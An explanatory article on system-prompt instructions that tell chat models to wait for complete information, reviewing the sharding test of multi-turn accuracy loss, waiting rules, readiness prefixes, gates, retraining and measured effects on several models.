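# Telling a chat model to wait for complete information before it answers: what such prompts do and why they often fail

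## Requests that arrive in pieces, and models that answer too soon

A chat model is a language model that replies to a person's messages in a conversation. Each message and its reply make up one turn. Before the first turn, the developer of a chat product can add a system prompt, a text that governs how the model behaves throughout the conversation. It may set a tone, describe the tools available to the model, or give rules about what the model may answer and when.

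People often leave necessary information out of a request. For example, someone asks for a function that sorts a list of customers, and mentions only two messages later that the list contains duplicates. The first message was an underspecified request, one that lacks information needed for a correct answer. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which hired annotators had to convey a complete instruction through a chat window, and conveyed all of it only 34% of the time. It also cites a 2024 finding by Christine Herlihy and colleagues that GPT-4 preferred to answer directly even when the question was underspecified. The result is a premature answer, a full answer given before the user has stated the information it depends on.

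One simple remedy is to tell the model in the system prompt to wait until it has all the information. Any such text is a waiting instruction, whether it only mentions that details may be missing or forbids an early answer. Waiting instructions are appealing largely because of one test that shows how much worse models do when a request arrives in pieces.

### The sharding test

Philippe Laban, Hiroaki Hayashi, Yingbo Zhou and Jennifer Neville, of Microsoft and Salesforce, first posted their test in May 2025. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, and Microsoft's project page for the test's code, *Lost in Conversation*, lists a best paper award. The test takes a problem with a known answer, cuts it into pieces (shards), and compares how a model does with the whole problem and with the pieces.

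One of their examples is a school maths problem in which Josh tries flipping a house. He buys it for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. How much profit does he make? The increase is 150% of the purchase price, or $120,000, so the house is now worth $200,000. Josh has spent $130,000, so his profit is $70,000.

In the sharded version, the user first says that a friend, Josh, has sold his home and asks what profit he made. The next three messages give the purchase price, the cost of the repairs and the 150% rise, in that order. In a fifth, the user says there is nothing more to add and repeats the question. Once the user has given all three figures, the conversation reaches sufficiency, meaning that the stated information determines the correct answer. A model that has the price and the rise but not the cost of the repairs can calculate a plausible profit of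 $120,000, but this is wrong because it leaves out the repairs.

The researchers prepared 90 to 120 such instructions for each of six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising sets of documents with citations. A language model proposed how to split each instruction into shards and reword them conversationally, and the researchers reviewed every item by hand. The first shard states the overall goal. Each of the others adds one detail and has to make sense in any order.

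A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It has all the shards, reads the conversation so far, picks the shard that fits best and rephrases it lightly. If the tested model asks what Josh paid for the house, the simulated user gives the purchase price next. It reveals at most one shard per turn, so the complete task is spread over several messages. The tested model starts with only the basic materials for the task, such as the layout of a database, and is not warned that the request will come in pieces. In the preprint, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) defend this choice by arguing that nobody in a practical setting knows beforehand that a conversation will run that way. Their main results therefore describe models that were not told to wait.

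Another component sorts each reply into one of seven types, adapted from Herlihy's earlier work. The examples below apply these types to Josh's house.

| Type of reply | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer attempt | A complete answer | A profit of $120,000 |
| Clarification | One short question about one point | A question about the cost of repairs |
| Interrogation | Several questions | A request for the price, the repair bill and the final value |
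| Discussion | Detailed treatment of the problem without an answer, a question or a refusal | An explanation that profit is value minus costs |
| Hedging | Several candidate answers under different assumptions | One profit if Josh paid for repairs, another if he did not |
| Refusal | A refusal without any follow-up question | A statement that the information does not suffice |
| Missing | Nothing | An empty reply |

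Clarifications, interrogations, discussions and refusals are all forms of deferral because they withhold the answer, whether or not they ask for the missing information. Only answer attempts are graded. This classification hardly matters for captions and summaries, since the model has to produce an updated text at every turn and every reply counts as an attempt.

The scoring is lenient because the system grades each attempt as it comes and counts only the best grade. The conversation ends at the first correct answer or when the shards run out. With five shards, a model gets up to five tries, while a model that receives the whole problem gets one, and a lucky guess in the second turn earns full marks. A premature answer carries no penalty of its own, so a model that answers $120,000 in the third turn and $70,000 in the fifth scores the same as one that gives no answer until the fifth. Early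 answers can therefore lower a model's score only by making its later replies worse.

A simulated user is a simplification. Real people change their minds, misunderstand terms and give up, and some never supply the last detail. Laban and colleagues therefore think their results probably understate the trouble in real conversations, which is plausible, though they didn't measure this. The simulation itself seems sound enough. When they checked several hundred conversations by hand, they found errors by the simulated user or the other components in fewer than 5%, and errors that hurt the tested model in fewer than 2%.

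### How much the models lost

The main experiment tested 15 models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Every model did worse on every task when the request came in pieces. The average drop was 39% in relative terms, so for every 100 points a model scored when given the whole problem at once, it scored about 61 when given the problem in pieces.

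Between these two conditions the researchers placed a control. They put all the shards of a problem into one message as a bullet list and had the model answer that. The score under this condition is the single-message accuracy, and it serves as the ceiling against which to judge a sharded conversation. The scores that Laban and colleagues give for GPT-4o show the pattern:

| Task (GPT-4o, scores out of 100) | Original wording | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
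|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 88.4 | 82.9 | 61.3 |
| Database queries | 93.6 | 91.7 | 42.3 |
| Tool calls | 96.1 | 97.1 | 65.0 |
| Table captions | 42.1 | 32.2 | 20.5 |
| Maths | 93.8 | 91.9 | 67.9 |
| Summaries | 23.9 | 23.9 | 10.6 |

Nearly all of the 39% drop must come from spreading the information over several turns, rather than from content lost when the problems were cut up and reworded. The bullet list in the middle column has the same cuts and rewording, yet across all models its scores were 95.1% of those for the original wording. Some of the smaller models fell further, to between 86% and 92%, apparently because rephrasing affects them more.

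However, spreading a task over several turns is not enough to produce the effect. In a side experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate German documents that arrived two sentences at a time, and found no real loss. The models only had to translate each new pair of sentences, whereas the cost of Josh's repairs changes the whole answer. The researchers also split 31 complex instructions into anywhere from two to eight pieces, and both models became much less dependable with just two.

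The stronger models of the time did not do much better in relative terms. The study included two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out a chain of thought before they reply. Their performance dropped about as much as that of the other models. Their replies were 33% longer on average, and Laban and colleagues suspect that longer replies bring more unfounded assumptions into the conversation.

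### Aptitude and unreliability

A chat model's replies to the same text vary, so the researchers ran each instruction ten times per model and condition. For each instruction, they calculated the mean score, aptitude and unreliability. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of the scores, roughly what the model achieves in its better runs. Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, the gap between good and bad runs.

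An example from the paper illustrates the distinction. Suppose a model always solves nine problems out of ten and never solves the tenth, for a mean of 90, and its mean falls to 60 when the problems come in pieces. It may now always solve six of the problems and never the other four, in which case its aptitude has dropped from 90 to 60 and its unreliability is still 0. Or it may solve the same nine problems, but each in only six or seven runs out of ten, in which case its aptitude stays at 90 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 90.

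The results for the 15 models look much more like the second case. Aptitude fell by about 16% on average, and unreliability rose by 112%. On the same sharded instruction, a model's good runs scored about 50 points higher than its bad ones. The definitions of aptitude and unreliability somewhat favour this result. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, two correct runs out of ten are enough for full aptitude, so a model that drops from ten correct runs to four loses none. Still, the figures show that the models can often solve the sharded problem, and that whether they do varies from run to run.

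Reducing randomness by setting a model's temperature parameter to zero, which makes it choose its most probable words almost every time, does not fix this. With the original wording, this setting cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points. In sharded conversations, unreliability was still about 30 points even with both the model and the simulated user at zero, because a tiny difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

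### Early and late answers

If the path a conversation takes matters, the model's first answer attempt is a natural place to look for where things go wrong. Laban and colleagues grouped their conversations by which fifth of the conversation contained that first attempt. They could do this only for code and maths, because in the other four tasks the models mostly attempted an answer in the first turn, which left nothing to compare.

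| First answer attempt in the | First fifth | Second fifth | Third fifth | Fourth fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 30.9 | 40.5 | 51.7 | 60.4 | 64.4 |
| GPT-4o | 36.0 | 41.4 | 56.2 | 65.6 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1 | 45.7 | 53.5 | 64.6 | 63.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.5 | 43.1 | 53.5 | 66.4 | 50.2 |

Models scored more than twice as high in conversations where they first attempted an answer late rather than early. All 15 models did better when that attempt came in the last fifth of the conversation than in the first fifth, although scores did not always rise steadily in between, as with DeepSeek-R1.

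The researchers' explanation is that an early solution has to contain guesses, and that the model fails to discard them when the user later says something different. In one of their sample conversations, the user asks for the total calories in a man's pastries without yet saying which pastries he has, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, describes four irrelevant ones. It keeps updating these invented pastries alongside the real information, and in the end reports the calories of the muffins alone. Correct programs from sharded conversations were also 27% longer than correct programs written from the whole request, which suggests that they contained leftovers from earlier drafts.

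This finding makes waiting look like the solution, but it is only a correlation. Nobody controlled when the models answered, so the problems that led to early answers may be ones the models would have gotten wrong anyway. Weaker models may also tend to answer early, which would distort the average row, though not the rows for single models.

The stopping rule, which ends a conversation at its first correct answer, could also add to the gap. If the fifths divide the turns that actually took place, a first attempt that succeeds always ends its conversation and so falls in the last fifth, while a first attempt in the earliest fifth must have failed, because the conversation continued. Some of the difference between 30.9 and 64.4 would then come from how the conversations are ended and divided.

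Even taken at face value, the score for the last fifth is below the ceiling of about 80, the average of the same 15 models' published scores on code and maths with the original wording. Only experiments with controlled timing can settle whether early answers cause the loss. The one-sentence hint that the researchers added to GPT-4o's system prompt barely changed its average score.

### The drop in newer models

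All of the models in that study are now old, but Laban's team has since repeated the six tasks with models from GPT-5 onward. The drop shrank from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's February 2026 news report *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Results improved most in Python, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) allows a more direct comparison of old and new models, because it put GPT-4o and its successors through the same procedure. It used 627 instructions from the same six task families. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 13.7 points lower when the request was sharded than when it was given whole. Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 points, GPT-4o 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 21.1 and the small open model Qwen3-14B 22.4. GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest OpenAI model in the group, therefore still had about 70%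 of GPT-4o's loss. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on whole requests but not the smallest loss, so a model's skill with whole requests is a poor guide to how well it handles sharded ones.

These figures are in absolute points, so they should not be compared with the 39%. Li and colleagues also graded only the final reply, at temperature zero, whereas the original test credited the best attempt. GPT-4o shows how much such choices matter, since it lost about 28 points by the original paper's scores and 19 here.

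Other groups have applied the design to new material. On sharded maths problems, *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports losses of at least 31% for its baseline models, before training meant to close the gap. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested 18 models on questions about videos, in 180,414 sharded dialogues. All 18 lost accuracy, even when the analysis excluded every question on which a reply had hit the length limit, so truncated answers cannot explain the result.

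Results for speech are more mixed. In *SCB* (2026), a benchmark for systems that listen and talk, four commercial systems kept between 67% and 94% of their single-message accuracy when the pieces came one at a time. A fifth system, LEGO, which chains separate components instead of processing audio natively, scored 77.5% either way.

The smallest losses come from factual questions that require a model to combine several facts. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, turned 750 such questions into conversations and measured how much the wording of each answer overlapped with that of the correct one. Ten models lost 17% on average when they answered from memory, and 11.7% when they could search a collection of documents using everything the user had said so far. The bullet-list control gave a different result here, because 2.5 of the 4.0 points that the models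 lost when answering from memory were lost even when the reworded pieces arrived in a single message. Spreading the pieces over turns accounted for only 1.5 points. With document search, GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores in both conditions but still lost 5.4 points on average. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, lost just 0.7, although the spread between its good and bad runs nearly doubled.

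## What the instructions say: hints, waiting rules and readiness prefixes

Waiting instructions come in three kinds. A hint only mentions that information may be missing and that the model may ask for it. A waiting rule forbids the model from answering until the user has stated every value the answer depends on. A readiness prefix is a label the model must put at the start of each reply to show whether it has enough information.

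To wait, the model has to judge whether the conversation contains enough information to answer, hold back its answer if it doesn't, tell the user what is missing, and notice when the wait is over. Each kind of instruction spells out some of these four steps and leaves the others to the model.

### The hint

Laban and colleagues gave GPT-4o a one-sentence hint that the user might not provide all the necessary information at once, and that "you can ask for clarifications if needed". The hint doesn't mention any particular kind of information, so they could use the same sentence for maths, code, database queries and tool calls.

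The hint gives the model background and a permission, but no orders, so a model that replies to the first message about Josh's house with an invented purchase price has not disobeyed it. The words "if needed" let the model decide whether it has enough information, but the hint gives no standard for deciding. Because the hint never requires the model to wait, it also doesn't specify when to stop waiting.

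### The waiting rule

The waiting rule in *Found in Conversation*, a Stanford paper from May 2026, is much stricter. The researchers wrote it for maths problems and placed it in the system prompt. It begins with the information that the user will provide details gradually over several messages. Four numbered clauses follow:

1. The model must not assume or guess any value that the user has not stated. The researchers even ban the phrase "let's assume".
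2. It must not compute a final answer until the user has provided every quantity that the calculation requires.
3. While anything is missing, it must reply with "I still need the following information to solve this" and a list.
4. As soon as it has enough stated values, it must calculate and present the answer, without hesitating or asking for confirmation.

Without clause 1, a model could easily get around clause 2 by assuming that Josh's repairs cost nothing, treating that as one of the required quantities and calculating a profit.

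A model could obey the first three clauses by asking for more details forever, because they only cover holding back and never require an answer. Clause 4 is meant to prevent this over-deferral, in which the model still gives no answer after the user has said everything needed. Over-deferral lowers the score in the sharding test, where a last reply without an answer counts as wrong.

Asking for confirmation is also risky. In the example of Josh's house, the user ends by saying there is nothing to add, but other sharded problems stop after the last detail, so a model that then asks whether this is everything will never get a reply.

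However, clause 4 can conflict with clause 2. In another problem that Laban and colleagues sharded, the user asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes, so he gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. If the user mentions the melting last, the model can divide 60 by 20 before then and get three hours. Clause 4 ends by telling the model to do the maths if the given values allow it, and here they do. Clause 2 forbids an answer because a required quantity is missing, but nothing in the conversation so far suggests that snowballs melt. The rule is more useful when the question itself shows that something is missing, as when someone asks about a profit without giving any prices.

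The rule's wording also ties it to maths. In one of the database tasks, the user asks for large stores and explains only later that a store is large if it has more products than average. A rule about quantities does not clearly cover a missing definition like this. Developers who want a waiting rule for other tasks have to work out what counts as complete information for each one, and an open-ended request may have no fixed set of details that would make it complete.

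### The readiness prefix

*Found in Conversation* also tested a readiness prefix for maths problems, in a prompt that opens with the same notice that details will arrive gradually. Before each reply, the model must decide whether it has everything it needs for the final answer, then begin with READY: NO or READY: YES. After a NO, it must say that information is still missing, without calculating or assuming anything. After a YES, it must immediately compute the answer from the stated values, show its work and end with the number on a marked line.

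The prefix also affects grading, because the researchers scored only replies marked YES and treated every NO as a deferral. A model that writes READY: NO and then gives the correct profit gets no credit for it.

The prefix makes errors easier to diagnose. When a model under a waiting rule answers too early, it may have wrongly assessed the information as complete, or it may have detected that something was missing and answered anyway. With a prefix, an early READY: YES suggests a wrong assessment, while an answer after READY: NO shows that the model did not act on its own assessment.

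A disadvantage is that the label comes first. A language model writes its reply from beginning to end, so unless it reasons before replying, as o3 does, it has to choose a label before it has written out any of the calculation. The need for the repair cost may become apparent only halfway through, after the model has written READY: YES.

The following table compares what the three instructions require at each step.

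| Step | Hint | Waiting rule | Readiness prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge sufficiency | Left to the model | Implied, with a standard: the user has stated every required quantity | Required in writing before every reply |
| Hold back the answer | Not required | Required | Required after READY: NO |
| Tell the user what is missing | Allowed | Required, as a list | The model must mention that something is missing, but need not name it |
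| Notice when the wait is over | Not mentioned | Required by clause 4 | Covered by the repeated check |

None of the three instructions explains how to work out which details a request needs. They differ in both strictness and what they tell the model. The hint says that details may come later, while the waiting rule and the prefix say that they will, which the developer of a general chat product usually can't know. That information alone might improve a model's performance. So if a waiting rule changes a model's accuracy, we can't tell whether this warning or one of the four clauses caused the change.

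### Gates, consolidation and retraining

Developers can also try to prevent or repair premature answers without telling the model to wait. One option is a gate, a separate component that decides at each turn whether the model may answer. In *Found in Conversation*, either GPT-4o-mini or a second run of the tested model acted as the gate and judged whether the conversation contained enough information. The tested model attempted an answer only after a YES, and its system prompt stayed the same.

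Consolidation means restating in one message everything the user has said, before the model answers. Laban and colleagues tried this in two ways. In one, the user repeated all the earlier pieces of the request along with each new one. In the other, the conversation ran normally, and then the user told the model in a final message that its previous solutions were wrong, listed all the pieces and asked it to try again. They also advise users of chat products to have the model gather their requirements into a single instruction, and to start a new conversation with that instruction. None of this stops the model from answering early, but it gives the model a complete request to work from later.

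Retraining changes the model so that it defers without any instruction. The first training stage in *Found in Conversation* used example conversations in which every reply before the last was a deferral. About 45% of these deferrals were questions and the rest were statements. The researchers kept the early deferrals general because they reasoned that a model couldn't plausibly identify the missing details from so little context. Requests for specific details came only in later turns, and a judge model had to confirm that each detail was missing and necessary. Yet their waiting rule requires the model to list missing items as soon as it receives the first message, when by their own reasoning it has little to base the list on.

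### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their assistants

Researchers wrote all of these waiting instructions for experiments. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends almost the reverse order for its own chat apps. According to the prompt of 9 November 2026, which appears in English in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), Claude "tries to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification" and avoids asking more than one question per reply. The May prompt, in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), already included both points. The September prompt, in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), has the same advice to try first but no limit on questions.

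A model can address a query without answering it. If someone asks for Josh's profit without giving any figures, Claude can explain that profit is the final value minus all the costs, and then ask for the purchase price. This would satisfy both Anthropic's advice and the waiting rule's ban on guesses. The advice and the rule conflict more when the model can produce something plausible immediately. If a user asks for a function to sort a list of customers, the natural way to address the query is to write it, but that answer is premature if the user has yet to mention the duplicates.

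The one-question limit conflicts with clause 3 of the waiting rule, which requires a full list of what is missing. This would make little difference in the sharding test, because the simulated user gives only one piece at a time. A real user could answer three questions in one message, but would need three messages if the model asked them one at a time.

Anthropic also tells Claude to look elsewhere for some missing details. If a user mentions "my team" and Claude doesn't know which team that is, the May prompt for Opus 4.8 tells it to search for a tool that can supply the answer before asking the user. When someone wants help deciding how to vote but hasn't shared their views or priorities, the November prompt for Opus 5 tells Claude to give a short, neutral overview and then ask what matters most to them.

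The November prompt has one clear exception, for over-the-counter medicines for children. When a person says that the medicine is for a child but gives neither the child's age nor weight, Anthropic wants Claude to ask for both. If Claude can't find the product's label, it must not give a dose from memory. This works like a small waiting rule with a definite list of values, and the stated reason is that a small error can seriously harm an infant or toddler. The rule does not apply to healthcare professionals asking for work, and the May prompt has no such section. The wording also doesn't cover what Claude should do when a parent gives only the child's age, even though the dose depends on weight.

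The published prompts apply to only some conversations with Claude. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes one version for current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, and does not publish the versions for other chats. Updates to these prompts do not apply to the Claude API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products. Developers who write a waiting rule there don't have to override Anthropic's sentence about trying first, although Claude's training may still favour an early attempt.

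OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes its guidance in the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) discusses misunderstandings as a risk when a model takes actions for a user. In one example, a user asks the model to clean up the desktop and the model deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate".

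This standard depends on what an assumption could affect and does not require complete information. It gives a model good reason to ask before deleting files, but not necessarily before drafting a function the user can easily correct. The phrase "as appropriate", like "if needed" in the hint, leaves the decision to the model.

Developers can set a stricter policy. OpenAI explains in its summary of the Spec that most of the document consists of guidelines that developers and users can override, and it ranks developers' instructions above users'. On paper, then, a waiting rule in a developer's system prompt takes precedence over both these guidelines and a user's request that the model just guess.

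## What the instructions did to accuracy

Three studies measured how waiting instructions affect accuracy, testing ten models in total. Average accuracy rose for four of the models and fell for six, and even the best instructions usually recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost to sharding.

### GPT-4o with the hint

Laban and colleagues added the hint to the end of GPT-4o's system prompt and reran the sharded conversations. They left out the caption and summary tasks, and the table compares the results for the other four.

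| Task (GPT-4o, scores out of 100) | Without the hint | With the hint | Change | Single-message accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 61.3 | 68.0 | +6.7 | 82.9 | 31% |
| Database queries | 42.3 | 45.2 | +2.9 | 91.7 | 6% |
| Maths | 67.9 | 68.7 | +0.8 | 91.9 | 3% |
| Tool calls | 65.0 | 59.0 | −6.0 | 97.1 | −19% |
| Average | 59.1 | 60.2 | +1.1 | 90.9 | 3% |

The last column gives each change as a share of the gap between the score without the hint and the single-message accuracy. On average, GPT-4o's gap was 31.8 points, and the hint recovered 1.1 of them. Laban and colleagues conclude that the hint affects the model's behaviour but does not keep it from getting lost.

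This small average combines two larger changes in opposite directions. The hint recovered almost a third of the gap for code but lowered tool-call scores by six points. The researchers don't explain why, but another of their analyses may help explain the difference. For each model and instruction, they sorted the ten sharded conversations by the average length of the model's replies, then pooled the results for all 15 models. In code, the conversations with the shortest replies scored 55.3 and those with the longest 42.5. Long replies also went with lower scores in maths and database queries. Tool calls were the exception, with the shortest replies scoring lowest, at 41.5, compared with 54.2 for replies of medium length.

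The hint helped GPT-4o with code and hurt it with tool calls. This may be because the hint led the model to ask more and write less, as a short reply is often a single question. That explanation is only a guess, because the researchers did not report how the hint changed the length of GPT-4o's replies.

The average change in accuracy is a poor predictor of the change in a particular product, because the same instruction might improve a coding assistant and harm an assistant that books flights by calling tools.

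### The waiting rule and the readiness prefix

The two stricter instructions had larger effects, and more of those effects were harmful. *Found in Conversation* tested both instructions on five open models, which anyone can download and run. The models have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and most of their names end with the count in billions. Two are Llama models from Meta. The others are Qwen2.5-7B from Alibaba, OLMo-2-13B from the Allen Institute for AI, and Phi-4 from Microsoft, the largest of the five.

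The researchers ran each of the 103 maths problems from the sharding test ten times, so every score below for a sharded conversation is based on about 1,000 conversations. They kept the original test's simulated user and its sorting of replies, and changed only the system prompt. The figures in brackets are changes from the score without an instruction.

| Model (maths, % correct) | No instruction | Waiting rule | Readiness prefix | Single-message accuracy |
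|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.2 | 29.4 (−9.8) | 27.2 (−12.0) | 60.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 | 31.3 (−13.4) | 39.9 (−4.8) | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.9 | 54.1 (−4.8) | 51.6 (−7.3) | 85.0 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 54.4 | 61.3 (+6.9) | 56.1 (+1.7) | 82.2 |
| Phi-4 | 61.2 | 67.9 (+6.7) | 68.2 (+7.0) | 89.4 |
| Average | 51.7 | 48.8 (−2.9) | 48.6 (−3.1) | 77.7 |

Each instruction lowered accuracy by about 3 points on average, but individual changes ranged from −13.4 to +7.0 points, so the average doesn't reliably predict the effect on any particular model.

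The worst case is Llama-3.1-8B under the waiting rule. It gave 30% fewer correct answers, and the gap between this accuracy and its single-message accuracy grew from 26.8 points to 40.2. In the best cases, OLMo-2-13B gained 6.9 points under the waiting rule and Phi-4 gained 7.0 with the readiness prefix. Both had been about 28 points below their single-message accuracy, so the instructions closed only about a quarter of the gap.

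Neither instruction was clearly better. The waiting rule lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy almost three times as much as the prefix did, but it raised OLMo-2-13B's accuracy far more than the prefix did.

Both instructions lowered the scores of the three smaller models and raised those of the two larger ones. This suggests that a model needs a certain size to benefit, but the evidence is weak because there were only five models, from four developers who trained them differently. The two Llama models were the only pair from one family, and the larger one's score fell less with the prefix but more under the rule, so size didn't consistently help.

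Despite these losses, the gap can be closed. After the retraining that *Found in Conversation* proposes, Llama-3.1-8B solved 71.7% of the sharded problems, about the same as its single-message accuracy before training. The model was capable of solving problems given in pieces, but neither instruction brought out that ability.

The test may have made the instructions look worse than they are, because the researchers wanted to show that retraining was necessary and used the prompts as baselines for comparison. They also report only one wording of each prompt, though their introduction calls prompting brittle because results depend so much on wording. A different wording might have prevented the Llama models' drop in accuracy, but it might equally have removed Phi-4's gain.

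Second, the scoring counts a model's best attempt, as in the original sharding test, so it favours models that answer often. A model that waits has fewer chances of a lucky guess. In maths problems, such guesses should rarely succeed before the user has given all the numbers, so the scoring probably explains only a small part of a 13-point loss.

### Four newer models and a user who answers questions

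*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, October 2026) avoids the second problem by grading only the result at the end of the conversation. The team, at ITMO University in Saint Petersburg, used four newer open models of 8 to 12 billion parameters: Qwen3.5-9B, IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, Google's Gemma-4-12B and Mistral's Ministral-3-8B. They also built a benchmark of 423 conversations. The model has to describe a data record in a sentence in 167 of them, write a small Python function in 164, and solve a school maths problem in 92.

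In one of the maths problems, Maria bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, donates a quarter of them and sells the rest for $2 each. She has 72 muffins, sells 54 and raises $108. The benchmark splits a problem like this into separate facts, and the user's script reveals one per turn in random order. This one has four, and the answer depends on all of them.

Some of the other conversations include facts the model doesn't need. For each conversation, the researchers decided in advance which facts together determine the answer, so they could label each of the 1,661 turns as answerable or not yet answerable. In 21% of the conversations, the information is complete before the last turn, so a turn's position alone isn't enough to infer its label.

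A language model generated the conversations, and eight of the researchers checked them. They repeatedly found lists of necessary facts that included details that only confirmed what a solver would assume by default. A second language model, from a different family, trimmed the lists. The researchers then dropped 81 of the 504 conversations, mostly maths problems in which the user asked the question last.

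The simulated user can answer questions. If the model asks how many muffins are on each tray, the user replies that each tray holds 12, even if another fact was next in the script. A separate language model (GPT-5.6 Terra) chooses which of the remaining facts answers the question, but the wording of each reply is fixed, so the user can't give away anything extra. If the question is vague, the user gives the next fact in the script. If none of the remaining facts answers it, the user says there are no further details. One person checked 60 of these exchanges and judged 56 correct. The user didn't reveal too much in any of them.

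A fair test of any prompt that encourages questions needs a user who answers them. If the user only followed a script, every question would waste a turn.

The team compared the models' normal behaviour with their behaviour under a prompt telling them to ask when unsure. Like the hint, this prompt leaves the model to judge whether it knows enough. At the end of each conversation, a program checked whether the number was right, the function behaved like a reference version, or the sentence contained all the required values.

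| Model (% of conversations with a correct result) | No prompt | Ask-when-unsure prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.4 | 75.9 | −0.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 59.8 | 81.1 | +21.3 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 50.6 | 45.9 | −4.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 81.1 | 76.6 | −4.5 |

Granite gained more from a waiting instruction than any other model in these multi-turn tests. It succeeded in 253 of the 423 conversations without the prompt and in 343 with it, which put it ahead of the other three models. The average over the four models rose by 2.9 points only because of Granite, as the other three lost 3.2 points on average.

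It is hard to say why Granite differed from the other three models. It had more room for improvement than Qwen3.5 or Ministral, but Gemma had even more and got worse. Size doesn't explain the difference either. Granite and Ministral each have about 8 billion parameters, yet Granite's score rose while Ministral's fell, and Gemma is the largest of the four. The scores also combine three kinds of task, so they don't show whether Granite improved on all three or mainly on one.

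The limit on reply length may have affected these results. Kamiński and colleagues cut off every reply after 384 tokens (words or word fragments), which truncated 31% of Granite's replies and 63% of Gemma's when the models simply replied to every turn. A truncated program fails however well the model understood the request, so a prompt can raise the score just by making replies shorter. If this were the only cause, though, Gemma should have gained more than Granite.

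### A prompt that helped on single questions

The same four models responded much more consistently to a prompt about questions that come in a single message. Kamiński and colleagues gave them 2,368 questions, half of which had no answer. The unanswerable half included maths problems with a quantity missing, questions about a passage that did not contain the answer, and questions that nobody can settle, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics. A model behaved correctly if it refused to answer the unanswerable questions and answered the rest correctly.

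A one-line abstain prompt had the model reply with a fixed refusal when a question was unanswerable. It raised the share of correct behaviour from 37.8% to 63.6% for Qwen3.5, from 37.8% to 61.1% for Granite, from 42.7% to 66.3% for Gemma, and from 31.5% to 58.2% for Ministral. All four gained between 23 and 27 points, including the three that had done no better or slightly worse with the ask-when-unsure prompt.

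Part of this gain was easy to get. Half of the questions had no answer, so a model that refused every question would have scored 50%, more than any of the four models scored without the prompt. With the prompt, they scored 8 to 16 points above 50%, a much smaller improvement than the raw gains suggest.

Single questions are also easier because the task ends when the model declines to answer. In a conversation, a model that holds back gets credit only if it later answers correctly. A prompt can therefore make a model more willing to hold back without improving its final results, and an abstain prompt that works well on incomplete single questions may not work across several turns.

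### How much could be chance

All of these scores would differ somewhat with other problems or new runs. *Found in Conversation* estimates this uncertainty for the scores without an instruction. The researchers repeatedly drew random samples from their 103 problems and from the ten runs of each, and recalculated the score each time. For Llama-3.1-8B, 95% of the results fell between 38.3 and 51.4. The intervals for the other four models are between 12.8 and 14.1 points wide. The paper gives no intervals for the scores with the two prompts.

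Seven of the ten prompt scores fall outside the interval for the same model without an instruction, but four of them are outside it by less than half a point. These four are both of Phi-4's gains, OLMo's gain under the waiting rule, and Qwen2.5's loss with the prefix.

This check is crude because it ignores the uncertainty in the prompt scores. It also ignores that every condition used the same 103 problems, which makes the comparison more precise. An unusually hard set of problems would lower both scores, so the difference between them varies less than it would if each condition used different problems.

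The paper's retraining results, which compare the same problems before and after, roughly indicate the margin of error for such a difference. Qwen2.5-7B gained 19.8 points from retraining, and the lower end of the 95% interval for that gain was at least 13.5, so the margin was at most about 6 points.

If the prompts have a similar margin of error, the three losses of roughly 10 to 13 points, all in Llama models, are very likely real. The four changes of around 7 points are borderline, and the remaining three could easily be chance. The estimate that a quarter of the gap was recovered is probably too high, because it comes from the best of ten results, which in noisy data tends to be partly luck.

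Laban and colleagues give no intervals for the hint. Their tasks have about as many instructions as this maths set, so if they again ran each instruction ten times, the margin would be about 6 points per task, and even the hint's effects on code and tool calls would be uncertain. The margin for the average over four tasks would be about 3 points, so the hint's true average effect on GPT-4o could be anywhere from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 4. Even a 4-point gain would be only an eighth of the gap, so the conclusion that the hint does not solve the problem is more certain than any of the figures for single tasks.

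The ITMO team ran each conversation once, at temperature zero. Qwen3.5's loss with the ask-when-unsure prompt was 2 conversations out of 423, which is too small to mean anything. Gemma and Ministral lost about 20 conversations each, and it is unclear whether that is more than chance. For comparison, when Kamiński and colleagues tested a gate on the same conversations, a 4-point difference for Ministral was not statistically significant, but an 8-point difference for Gemma was. Granite gained 90 conversations, which is far too many to be chance.

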